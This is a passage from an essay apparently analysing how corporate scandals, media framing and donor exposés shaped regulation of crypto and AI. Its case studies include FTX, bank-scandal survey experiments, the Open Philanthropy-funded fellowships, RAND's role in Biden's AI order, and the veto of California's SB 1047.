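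The news coverage people read about FTX probably explains most of the contradiction. The team analysed two months of it and found that The New York Times and MSNBC wrote much more about regulation than about morality, while Fox News and The Wall Street Journal did the reverse. Conservative outlets also gave a lot of attention to the donations to Democrats. The outlets' audiences seem to have learned different lessons, as 41% of Republicans but only 18% of Democrats blamed the moral failings of FTX's executives. People who blame the losses on bad executives have little reason to think a new rule would have prevented them.

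The story in the experiment combined both explanations. The researchers assembled it from articles in The New York Times, the New York Post and CNN, and printed it without a logo so readers could not dismiss it because of its source. It described how Bankman-Fried secretly took his clients' money and said that unclear rules had made the fraud easier. The point about unclear rules was probably new to many Republicans. Democrats were already close to the top of the scale before they read anything, at 4.18 compared with 3.78 for Republicans, so their scores had less room to rise.

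Differences among right-wing respondents also support this account. Of those who had learned about FTX from a left-leaning outlet, 26% blamed weak regulation, compared with 12% of those who had learned about it from a right-leaning one. However, conservatives who read The New York Times may be less conservative than those who watch Fox News, so the outlet may not explain the whole difference.

Even among people who had not heard of the FTX scandal, only Republicans reacted to the story, which is further evidence against the explanation that Democrats didn't react because they already knew about it. The researchers had predicted that readers of both parties would want more regulation, so the party difference surprised them and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

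Still, the two studies together suggest that Republicans' resistance to crypto rules in 2022 depended on which explanation reached them. Conservative media could easily use Bankman-Fried's donations to tell a story about a corrupt Democrat, and no politician can make the whole country read the same article without a news outlet's logo. By contrast, newspapers of every kind told roughly the same story about the Goldman Sachs emails.

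### How the crypto industry recovered

When FTX failed, the Senate was considering a crypto bill that would have given most of the oversight to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small agency that the industry preferred to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Bankman-Fried had been the bill's most prominent supporter. His arrest discredited it, and nobody assembled a majority for a stricter one. Prosecutors then convicted him under ordinary fraud laws, which made it harder to argue that the country needed new laws.

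The SEC pursued crypto companies aggressively for the rest of Joe Biden's presidency, but this policy was easier to reverse than a statute would have been. Under Trump the agency reversed course, and its new chair, Paul Atkins, had once advised the industry, as NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) noted.

The crypto industry meanwhile built Fairshake, a super PAC that raised more than $200 million for the 2024 elections, mostly from the companies Coinbase and Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It spent about $40 million opposing Sherrod Brown, a crypto-sceptical Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and he lost. It also spent about $10 million each supporting the Democratic Senate candidates Ruben Gallego in Arizona and Elissa Slotkin in Michigan, who both won. Most of its advertisements did not mention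 cryptocurrency.

Fairshake may not have decided any of these races. Trump won Ohio by eleven points, and Brown would have been in trouble there even without crypto money against him. But other politicians could see that opposing the industry might bring $40 million of hostile advertising, and that few voters would thank them for it. Weigel (2025) observed in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that only a small minority of Americans own cryptocurrency. The anger over FTX had faded by 2024, while the companies were as interested in the subject as ever and had a fund to spend on it. Leading the Future later adopted the same electoral plan for AI.

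In July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first major federal law on cryptocurrency. It covers stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar, and it makes issuers hold a dollar of safe assets for every dollar of tokens. The Senate passed it by 68 votes to 30. Gallego and Slotkin were among the 18 Democrats who voted for it, so their votes are weak evidence of what Fairshake's money bought. The act protects people who hold stablecoins, but it did not set general rules for exchanges like FTX. The industry wanted the act because legal recognition would bring in new customers.

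Those rules were supposed to come in the Clarity Act, a bill of more than 600 pages that would divide oversight between the SEC and the CFTC and give the CFTC the larger share. The House passed a version in 2025. On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on taking it up, short of the 60 votes it needed, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026). Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming was still arguing for the bill in November.

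A Coinbase executive now made the argument reformers had been making since 2022, telling NPR it was an "abomination" that tens of millions of people were investing without clear oversight. Democrats, however, blocked the bill because they thought its rules far too lenient. PYMNTS's *Senate Clarity Act Vote Tees Up Crypto Collision With Traditional Finance* (2026) described the centre of the fight as a dispute between banks and crypto companies over how far crypto companies should move into banking. The crypto industry had therefore used its money to win a narrow law with support from both parties, but it could not win the broad one against a united opposition and a rival industry. Four years after FTX failed, the United States still had no general law for crypto exchanges.

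### Doubts about the optimistic view

The media scholar Dave Karpf admires *Billionaire Backlash*, but he thinks it describes a political system that is disappearing. Culpepper and Lee's mechanism works only if a story reaches the whole public before either party has claimed it. Karpf's example is the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, where Haugen first revealed her identity. Since then Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle, has bought CBS for his son David. Elon Musk owns X, formerly Twitter, and Jeff Bezos closely controls The Washington Post's editorial positions.

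Karpf sees this as a backlash by billionaires against the public and fears it could prevent scandals from starting. In a few pages on media ownership in their last chapter, Culpepper and Lee suggest that governments press for a more truthful public sphere, with services such as NewsGuard, which rates news sites for reliability. Karpf finds this halfhearted.

None of the four cases directly supports Karpf's fear. Every large news organisation covered FTX, Exxon's research and Haugen's documents, and the bills failed for other reasons. But the FTX study does show that conservative outlets could change what a scandal meant to their readers without suppressing it, and an owner who wanted to protect an industry could do the same. Karpf's concern is also more pressing for AI than for oil or banking, because some of the men he names run companies that build AI.

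Lee conceded to Grossmann that nobody could renew democracy by "stitching together a bunch of corporate scandals". He also acknowledged that powerful companies can probably get away with blaming a few individuals, as many Republicans did over FTX. But he argues that public discontent grows each time this happens and makes the next scandal more dangerous. That may be true, but it is hard to test, because every scandal that changed nothing would count as having built pressure for a later one. Culpepper is more modest about crypto, where he thinks another large scandal would lead to regulation only if left and right came to explain it the same way.

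## What experiments and legislative records show about scandal and regulation

There is much better evidence that scandals change public opinion than that they change laws. Experiments can measure whether news of a scandal changes what people want from government, and long records of scandals and laws can show whether governments then act. Histories of famous scandals can show how public anger changes a law, but not how often this happens.

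### The "Banklash" experiments

*Banklash*, by Culpepper, Jung and Lee, surveyed 27,673 people in Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland and the United States in early 2020. In a follow-up experiment, 17,474 of them each read one of eight short news articles.

Five of the articles described a scandal at a large bank in the reader's country. One gave only the basic story, one added comments from a left-wing party, one added comments from a right-wing party, one blamed the scandal on cosy relations between banks and their regulators, and one followed a single victim. The other three articles were a flattering piece about a bank's chief executive, a neutral report on bank earnings, and a control story about the ordinary business of a company outside banking.

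The researchers used real scandals and wording from real newspapers. American participants read about Wells Fargo, which had opened millions of accounts without its customers' approval, and French participants read about a trader who lost billions of euros at Société Générale (The Journalist's Resource, *How news coverage affects views of bank regulation after financial scandals*).

Everyone then said whether they agreed with six statements, including that executives who take reckless risks should go to jail and that government should not limit bankers' bonuses. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5, with higher scores for people who wanted stricter rules. Readers of the scandal articles scored 0.10 to 0.13 points higher than readers of the control article. The flattering article had no significant effect.

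These shifts are small, at 13% to 17% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If views follow a bell curve and half of a country's voters want at least a certain amount of regulation, about 55% to 57% would want that much after everyone had read the article. That could decide a close ballot measure, but it would not win over a hostile public.

A real scandal might have a larger effect than one described in an experiment, because people hear about it for weeks rather than once, or a smaller effect, because nobody has to read about it.

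The article about victims did no better than the plain account, though Lee told Grossmann that he had expected stories about victims to be the most persuasive. Conservatives and liberals both became more supportive of regulation, even when the article quoted a politician from the other side. Culpepper told The Journalist's Resource that many of his colleagues would have expected readers to follow their own party.

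One likely reason the banks didn't divide Americans by party, as FTX did, is that the parties had not taken clear and opposing positions on bank regulation. Bank regulation was also a hard issue. In each of the six countries, at least 40% of people said they understood finance only slightly or not at all.

Between August and October 2020, the team repeated the experiment with a different scandal in each country, using only the type of article that blames cosy relations between banks and officials.

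| Country | February to May 2020, all five scandal articles | August to October 2020, one article on a new scandal |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | significant rise | +0.09 |
| France | significant rise | +0.10 |
| Germany | significant rise | no significant effect |
| United States | significant rise | no significant effect |
| Britain | no significant effect | +0.10 |
| Switzerland | no significant effect | no significant effect |
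| All six together | +0.10 to +0.13, depending on the article | +0.06 |

The overall effect survived, but it was only half as large as the effect of the same type of article in the spring. The American article, about Goldman Sachs, had no effect, even though the bank's emails had helped Dodd-Frank pass the Senate ten years earlier. Culpepper and colleagues attribute the American result to the heated election campaign of September 2020, and the German result to peculiarities of the article used there. They had not predicted either exception, so both explanations need testing. If they are right about the election, a corporate scandal may influence Americans less during campaigns, when candidates are most eager to talk about one.

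Switzerland fits the idea of latent opinion better, because there was less existing resentment there for a scandal to activate. When people were asked how much they trusted big banks on a scale from 1 to 9, the most common answer was 5 in Switzerland and 1 in the other five countries.

### Angry readers who did not change their minds

Anger alone does not always change what people want from government. A Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, spent much of 2018 exposing misconduct in Australian banks. That December, for *Media Frames, Partisan Identification and the Australian Banking Scandal*, Culpepper and Lee tested three articles they had assembled from local press coverage.

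The first article described the victims of a bank that had charged fees for services it never provided, and ended by calling for the big banks to be broken up. Its account of the scandal was close to the opposition Labor Party's. The second article blamed a weak regulator, as the governing Liberal Party did, and demanded jail terms. The third included both accounts and added that both parties had let the banks capture the system.

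All three articles made readers angry and disgusted, whatever their party, but only the mixed article changed views on policy, and only among people who did not identify with a party. Culpepper and Lee had expected the mixed article to have the least influence and the victims' story the most.

The result for party messages was different in the 2020 experiment, where articles quoting politicians worked about as well as the others. Anger also played a larger role. CORDIS's *Banks, Popular Backlash, and the Post-Crisis Politics of Financial Regulation*, a report for the European Union on the whole research project, concludes that scandal stories raised support for regulation partly by making people angry. Anger seems to help, but the Australians were also very angry and mostly kept their original opinions. Campaigners cannot assume that an angry public has come to support their bill.

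### Telling voters who paid

Much of the hostility in AI policy is about who paid for a message rather than what a company did. Political scientists have used campaign advertisements to test how much who paid matters to voters.

Unknown independent groups have an advantage over candidates when they run attack ads, because voters punish a candidate for a nasty ad but can't vote against a group. Washington Monthly's *Are Attack Ads by Independent Groups More Effective* (2012) described an experiment in which Deborah Brooks and Michael Murov showed Americans attack ads about an invented election. Ads from unknown independent groups worked better overall than ads from candidates. *Attacks without consequence?* (Dowling and Wichowsky, 2015) reported three experiments that changed only an ad's sponsor, and found that candidates benefit from having someone else "do their dirty work", especially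 an independent group.

Naming the donors behind an unknown group's attack makes it less effective. *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (Dowling and Wichowsky, 2013) found that people who learned who had funded such an attack were more supportive of the candidate it targeted.

Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, compared different ways of telling viewers. They recruited 2,020 people online and showed them a professionally made ad attacking Mike Erickson, a fictional state senator. Only the statement at the end varied:

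- One version named the sponsor, an invented group called USA Forward.
- Another added that the group "does not disclose the identity of its donors".
- Another listed the group's largest donors, including a man who had given $3 million.
- In another, Erickson's opponent took responsibility for the ad.
- The control version had no statement.

Every version of the ad hurt Erickson. His rating fell by more than one point on a five-point scale, and only 16% of viewers said they would vote for him. He did best when the ad came from his opponent or listed the donors. However, the donor list made a statistically significant difference to his vote only when compared with the version that admitted keeping donors secret. Viewers who learned that the donors were secret did not hold it against the ad.

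This suggests that naming the backers of an AI super PAC can weaken its ads slightly, while accusing it of using "dark money" without naming anyone may do little. But the experiment was limited. Its ad complained about "special interests", which may have made every version seem suspect. The donors were also invented, so viewers had no opinion of them, whereas a real list might include a billionaire they already disliked.

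It may not matter much whether the donors are rich. Three members of the same team had earlier compared groups funded by small donors with groups funded by large ones, and found that disclosure did not favour the small-donor groups. Viewers may discount an ad once they see who paid for it, whoever that is.

Hiding donors also seems to help political groups in real elections, although the evidence is weak. In the 2014 state elections, nonprofits that hid their donors were on the winning side in 63% of the races they spent on, compared with just under half for independent groups as a whole, according to a count cited by Dowling and colleagues. But those nonprofits may have chosen easier races.

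All these experiments measured how voters respond to an ad, so they provide little evidence about an advocate's standing with legislators. A legislator deciding whether to take an advocate's advice may have known for years who funds the advocate, and a news story about the funding may matter to her mainly because her opponents can now use it.

### Two centuries of scandals and rules

The broadest evidence on what happens after a scandal comes from accounting research. For *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2018) searched newspapers, legal records and academic histories in 26 countries for the years 1800 to 2015. They found 2,244 corporate scandals and 1,081 new regulations, mostly about financial reporting and investor protection. They counted scandals whether or not a law followed, which avoids the tendency of case histories to favour scandals remembered for the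 laws that came after them.

For each country and year, the study recorded whether there had been at least one scandal and whether there had been at least one new regulation. It then tested whether scandals in the previous three years helped predict regulation, after allowing for the country's wealth, its inflation and how much it had already been regulating.

A country that had a scandal in each of the previous three years was about 6 percentage points more likely to introduce a regulation than a country that had none. The average chance in any year was 21%, so this would raise it to roughly 27%. Whether the country had recently introduced other regulations was a better predictor, adding about 13 points.

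Lee had a similar exercise in mind when he conceded to Grossmann that the pooled effect of all scandals might be neither big nor very positive. Hail and colleagues did find a positive effect, but it was absent before 1946 and after 1970. It appeared in emerging economies but not in developed ones. When they looked at just accounting scandals and accounting rules, the effect held only in the least demanding version of their test.

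Scandals and laws may also share a cause. A financial crash exposes frauds that rising prices had hidden, and it gives governments a reason to regulate even if nobody reads about the frauds. The researchers controlled for financial crises in each country, which made little difference to the link between scandals and later regulation. But when they also controlled for whatever affected all countries in a given year, the link became only marginally significant.

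The test found no effect since 1970, but it could easily have missed a real one because there were so few years without scandals for comparison. The 26 countries had about 33 scandals a year in that period, compared with about 4 a year before it, and Britain had only six years without one. Even so, this evidence is weakest for rich countries in recent decades, and those countries are now deciding how to regulate AI.

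A count of regulations doesn't measure how strict they were. Hail and colleagues counted standards from private accounting bodies as well as statutes, and they note that a regulator influenced by an industry might issue rules to look busy.

They also found that new regulation was followed by more scandals. Companies may have moved their misconduct to areas the rules didn't cover, or officials may not have enforced the rules. The rise could also mean that regulation was working, because a new law can turn tolerated behaviour into a punishable offence. In 1977, for example, Congress banned American companies from bribing foreign officials, which many had treated as a normal business cost. The securities regulator brought 8 cases in the next ten years and more than 50 within twenty years.

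### From public opinion to statute

Media attention seems to affect the agenda. Researchers on Culpepper's project analysed coverage of banks in six countries from 2007 to 2018. Just after the financial crisis, newspapers mostly discussed regulation in connection with the crash and the bailouts. From 2012, coverage of regulation rose and fell with coverage of scandals, according to CORDIS.

Scandals may lead to regulation, but regulation may also lead to more reported scandals. Hail and colleagues also counted how often newspapers mentioned scandals and regulators over two centuries. A 1% increase in mentions of scandals was followed by a 0.03% increase in mentions of regulators. The reverse effect was twice as large, perhaps because an active regulator uncovers things for reporters to write about.

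The bank studies do not show that countries whose voters respond strongly to scandals change their laws the most. CORDIS reports that the most significant reforms since 2008 came in the United States, Britain and Switzerland, the countries where banks have a reputation for being most powerful. But scandal stories raised support for regulation in both of the 2020 experiments only in Australia and France, and in Switzerland they raised it in neither. This is a rough comparison of six countries, most of the reforms came years before the experiments, and countries with huge banks had more to fix after 2008. Still, it is a reason not to predict legislation from opinion data alone.

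A survey answer doesn't show whether someone would change their vote over the issue. Scandals can also put pressure on an industry without involving voters. Lee told Simon that Upton Sinclair's exposé of the meatpackers halved American beef sales almost immediately. An industry losing customers that quickly has its own reasons to accept government inspection. AI companies would face similar pressure only if a scandal made people or businesses stop using their products.

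Congressional hearings have an uneven record. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, House Republicans accepted a corporate governance law in 2002 that they had opposed weeks earlier. The Goldman Sachs hearing ended a filibuster. But the hearings on Facebook and Exxon produced none of the federal laws reformers wanted.

The evidence on lobbying is more systematic. For their book *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed a random sample of 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington, each for up to four years. Policy did not change at all on about 60% of them. They found only a weak link between how much money a side had and whether it won. One reason was that existing policy already reflected the influence of groups that had been powerful in the past, so when one side spent money to change it, the other side often spent money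 to defend it.

If this still holds, exposing a large political fund may change policy less than either its critics or its donors expect. In Congress, whoever wants nothing to pass has the advantage. That puts AI safety advocates at a disadvantage when they ask for a federal law, and the industry at the same disadvantage when it asks Congress to override state AI laws.

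## 2023 and 2024: reports on the donors behind AI safety policy

In 2023, reporters began tracing the money behind AI safety policy. Much of it came from effective altruists, whose movement's most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been charged with fraud in December 2022.

### Effective altruism after FTX and the OpenAI crisis

According to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026), Sam Bankman-Fried was effective altruism's standard bearer until his fraud conviction damaged its reputation. The jury convicted him on 2 November 2023. Fifteen days later, OpenAI's board removed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Two of the directors who had voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties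 to effective altruism, and both left the board. Many people in Silicon Valley blamed the movement for Altman's removal, although the directors had not given AI safety as their reason.

These episodes gave the movement's opponents a useful insult, but its supporters did not immediately lose their access to government. The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants lawmakers to concentrate on AI's present harms, complains that fears of human extinction got the most attention in 2023. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held an international summit on such risks that November, a year after FTX failed. The FTX survey study covered Americans' views on cryptocurrency rules but not on effective altruism, so the best evidence of the movement's standing is who kept getting jobs and meetings.

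### The Horizon fellows

On 13 October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that gives people with technical backgrounds about ten weeks of policy training and then places them for a year or two.

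Lazzaro (2023) reported in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that some of the placements were in important offices. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was relying on Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to help him prepare AI legislation, and each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal, a senior member of a committee that had just unveiled plans to license AI developers, also had such a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

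The arrangement was legal. Lazzaro attributes it to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits pay people who work temporarily in government. But critics told Politico that it was a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to AI companies. It had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Dustin Moskovitz, its main funder, was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021 (Washington Examiner, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, 2026). The critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would restrict the companies now.

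Politico had established who was paying and where the fellows worked, but the claim that this arrangement steered policy was an inference. Lazzaro wrote that the fellows were "directly influencing AI policy" without giving an example of a bill that one of them had changed.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the charge that November in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Open Philanthropy had incubated the programme and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 fellows, but Zwetsloot said he had run it independently. Horizon took no policy positions, refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes, and let the fellows and their hosts decide what to work on. Some fellows were auditing AI tools for fairness, and one had helped run the government's free Covid test programme. Some fellows came from AI companies, but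 Zwetsloot said some former employees were quite critical of those companies.

His reply covers instructions from donors but not the choice of fellows. A donor who worries about human extinction doesn't need to tell fellows what to think if the programme attracts people who already agree. But the host offices also chose their fellows, and a senator could decline a match.

### RAND and President Biden's order

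In December 2023, Politico reported in its second investigation that the RAND Corporation, a think tank that has advised the American government since the 1940s, had played a key part in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI. The order, which Biden signed on 30 October, directed federal agencies to carry out more than 100 tasks. Section 4 required companies developing the most powerful models to report their plans and safety tests to the government.

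RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, according to VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*. Politico described RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and its senior information scientist, Jeff Alstott, as "well-known effective altruists" who had worked together in Biden's White House. Matheny had also been a member of the trust that oversees Anthropic.

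A RAND spokesperson said it had made initial recommendations for some of the provisions in Biden's executive order on AI, while Politico reported that its staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts. In DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), the spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday says that RAND exists to research important topics and share what it learns. An anonymous AI researcher argued that if RAND had proposed key provisions, and not just helped officials write up their own priorities, it had gone from a "technical assistance operation" to an "influence operation". Liberty Nation, a conservative commentary site, repeated this criticism.

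Some evidence supports the researcher's view. Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, later pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. But that testimony was public, so RAND had argued openly for those measures six weeks before Biden adopted them, and only its role in the drafting was hidden.

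It is harder to show that Open Philanthropy chose the recommendations. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* (2024) describes a later gift that let Matheny spend $2.5 million at his discretion. He put it into a training programme and a research fund. Such terms give a donor little control over the wording of an order, but they let it back someone whose views it already knows. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had been impressed with Matheny's past work.

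### What the companies paid for

Technology companies were also paying for advice to Congress, where the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed a team of AI fellows with money from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. The five companies provided about 35% of the programme's operating funds, according to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, which drew on another Politico report. Most of the association's other technology fellowships relied on the federal government or scientific foundations. The companies had a direct commercial stake in AI legislation, so the conflict of interest was clearer than in Horizon's case, although they supplied only a minority of the money.

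The best-documented exposé of the period, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), was also about a company. It appeared in June 2023, while Altman was touring world capitals and calling for AI regulation, and it published documents that Time had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. They included a seven-page paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022 about the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, should not count as "high risk", a label that brings strict duties of transparency and human oversight. It also wanted officials to drop an amendment that would have applied the label to systems whose output could pass for human work.

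The text the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 included neither of the measures OpenAI had objected to. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. The Parliament did add a smaller set of duties for "foundation models", including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material, and OpenAI supported that separate category. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that the Act had changed a great deal since then.

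Perrigo could compare a lobbyist's requests with the text legislators then wrote, as researchers did for the GDPR. This comparison is better evidence of influence than a salary, but it does not prove that OpenAI caused the changes, because Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction.

The timing also limited the exposé's potential effect. Snowden's leaks came before the European Parliament voted on the GDPR, but Perrigo's article came out six days after Parliament voted on the AI Act. Only the final negotiations between the EU's institutions remained, and public outcry had less influence when the GDPR reached that stage.

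### Hidden influence or scarce help

Critics of Open Philanthropy think it lets a billionaire buy influence that voters cannot detect, while its defenders think it pays for help that Congress needs and has failed to hire for itself.

Congress lacks people who understand AI, and someone will fill the gap. Zwetsloot argued that the country "cannot rely exclusively on companies" to govern technologies this important. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* similarly argued in 2026 that, without its own experts, Congress depends on briefings that companies sponsor and that favour those companies. The difference in spending also supports the defenders. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, while Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

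But the complaint is fair whatever one thinks of effective altruism, because everyone in a meeting knows whom a lobbyist represents, while a fellow works inside the office as a member of staff. Outsiders also can't easily count the people federal agencies take on under the 1970 act, because agencies don't have to report them to the government's personnel office.

Ben Buchanan's case shows how hard it is to infer control from a payment. He joined Biden's White House from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely, and helped design the limits on selling advanced chips to China. Georgetown continued to pay him, but the federal government reimbursed the university each month. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had complied with every ethics rule, had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and was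 one of many experts whom presidents of both parties had hired this way. The newspaper disapproved of the arrangement but acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

A donor can give Congress expertise it badly needs and still have too much say over which experts it gets. More funders with different views would reduce that problem, and permanent staff would reduce it further. Zwetsloot himself said that government needs this expertise in-house and that fellowships are not a long-term solution.

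### Letters from Congress

The first congressional letter was about the quality of safety research. On 14 December 2023, the day before Politico's RAND story, six members of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, which was setting up an AI Safety Institute. The committee's leaders, the Republican Frank Lucas and the Democrat Zoe Lofgren, worried that the institute would give grants to outside groups whose findings were "often self-referential" and had not faced expert criticism, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023). The members sent the letter although the committee had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy.

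Ten weeks later, three of the six signatories (Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte) asked for an extra $10 million for the same institute, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) says that Heinrich, Rounds and Young, the senators whose Horizon fellows Politico had reported on, had joined Maria Cantwell in seeking $10 million for it in January. A critic could attribute the senators' letter to Open Philanthropy's money, but that explanation works less well for the House members, who had just questioned the field's standards. In early 2024, members of both parties were still willing to publicly support funding for AI safety research.

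On 1 July 2024, Cruz wrote to the Commerce Department and three other agencies to ask who had carried out Biden's order. The agencies had finished all the tasks due within 180 days but had hired only 150 people for AI roles. In the letter to Commerce, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he cited Politico's Horizon story as grounds for "reasonable concerns" that fellows were serving their funders. He demanded the name, title and duties of everyone working at the department under such fellowship programmes. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported the inquiry eight days later.

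Cruz announced the investigation in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. He named Moskovitz as a leader of effective altruism and concluded that "large AI technology companies" were shaping policy from the inside. Cruz was treating a philanthropist who funds calls for strict rules as a representative of companies that mostly oppose them. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic gave him some basis for this, but only for that one company.

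At a committee meeting on 31 July, Cruz said that AI entrepreneurs exaggerated the dangers of their own products, then placed former employees in government to write rules that would protect them from competitors, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He called this regulatory capture. The committee voted 14 to 12 along party lines to block his amendment rescinding Biden's order, and Republicans signalled that they wanted Donald Trump to rescind the order if he won in November, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024).

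In September, Cruz asked RAND to explain its part in the order and to identify everyone who had worked on it. His letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) relied on Politico for its account of the drafting and of Open Philanthropy's grants. He spent more of the letter accusing RAND of helping the Biden administration censor social media and arguing that the AI order would extend the censorship. Republicans were already complaining about government control of speech, and Politico's reporting gave Cruz evidence for that complaint.

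After Trump won the election, Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, had failed to register as a foreign agent. Cruz, who was about to become chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to the centre's lobbying of American officials and to an AI policy conference it had co-hosted in San Francisco, according to the committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). The centre told FedScoop that it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate with the authorities.

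### California's SB 1047

In California, opponents used the same donor ties against a bill that was close to becoming law. SB 1047, by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut down models under their control. The state attorney general could have taken action against them if those models caused serious harm. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers.

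One of SB 1047's official co-sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that received money from Open Philanthropy. Fortune (2024) reported that when a list of supporters with links to effective altruism circulated, Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, dismissed it as "EA just doing EA things". Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* named Bankman-Fried as a backer of the AI safety movement, alongside Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Pirate Wires wrote that the Center for AI Safety had "all but authored" the bill. On the same site, Ball's *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* accused Wiener of defending the effective altruists' position against overwhelming resistance.

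Supporters tried to separate the bill from the movement's more dramatic fears. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm told KQED that people could support it without believing that an AI would wake up and kill everyone, because AI might also help hackers attack power grids or someone build a biological weapon. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill. Wiener pointed out that leading companies had already promised the White House to take safety measures.

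The bill's opponents also had money at stake. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, which both own shares in OpenAI, published a letter against the bill from 140 startup founders. Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers long letters of objection. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) noted that opponents stressed the cost of compliance for small businesses and said little about the whistleblower protections. OpenAI also opposed the bill, fifteen months after Altman had told Congress that regulation was "essential". Anthropic first opposed it and later wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain.

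The attacks on donors did not stop the legislature from passing SB 1047. The Assembly passed it by 41 votes to 9 on 28 August 2024, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. By then eight Democratic members of Congress, including Lofgren, had written to Governor Gavin Newsom about its possible effect on California's "innovation economy", and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had called the bill ill-informed.

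Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security" (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not mention effective altruism or the sponsors' donors.

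Governors don't usually list their political motives, so this omission is weak evidence. The economic argument still seems the more likely cause, because it came from some of the state's largest companies and most senior Democrats. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a sympathetic account of the supporters' campaign, says Andreessen Horowitz got most of the attention online but may not have had the most political clout. Attacks on the donors probably made the bill easier to dismiss as the project of a small sect, but they aren't needed to explain the veto.

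Supporters believed that most Californians were on their side, but no scandal had yet made voters willing to punish a governor over AI safety. Wiener also had no ballot measure to threaten legislators with, unlike Alastair Mactaggart in 2018. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) promised to keep working on AI safety legislation.

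### What had changed by January 2025

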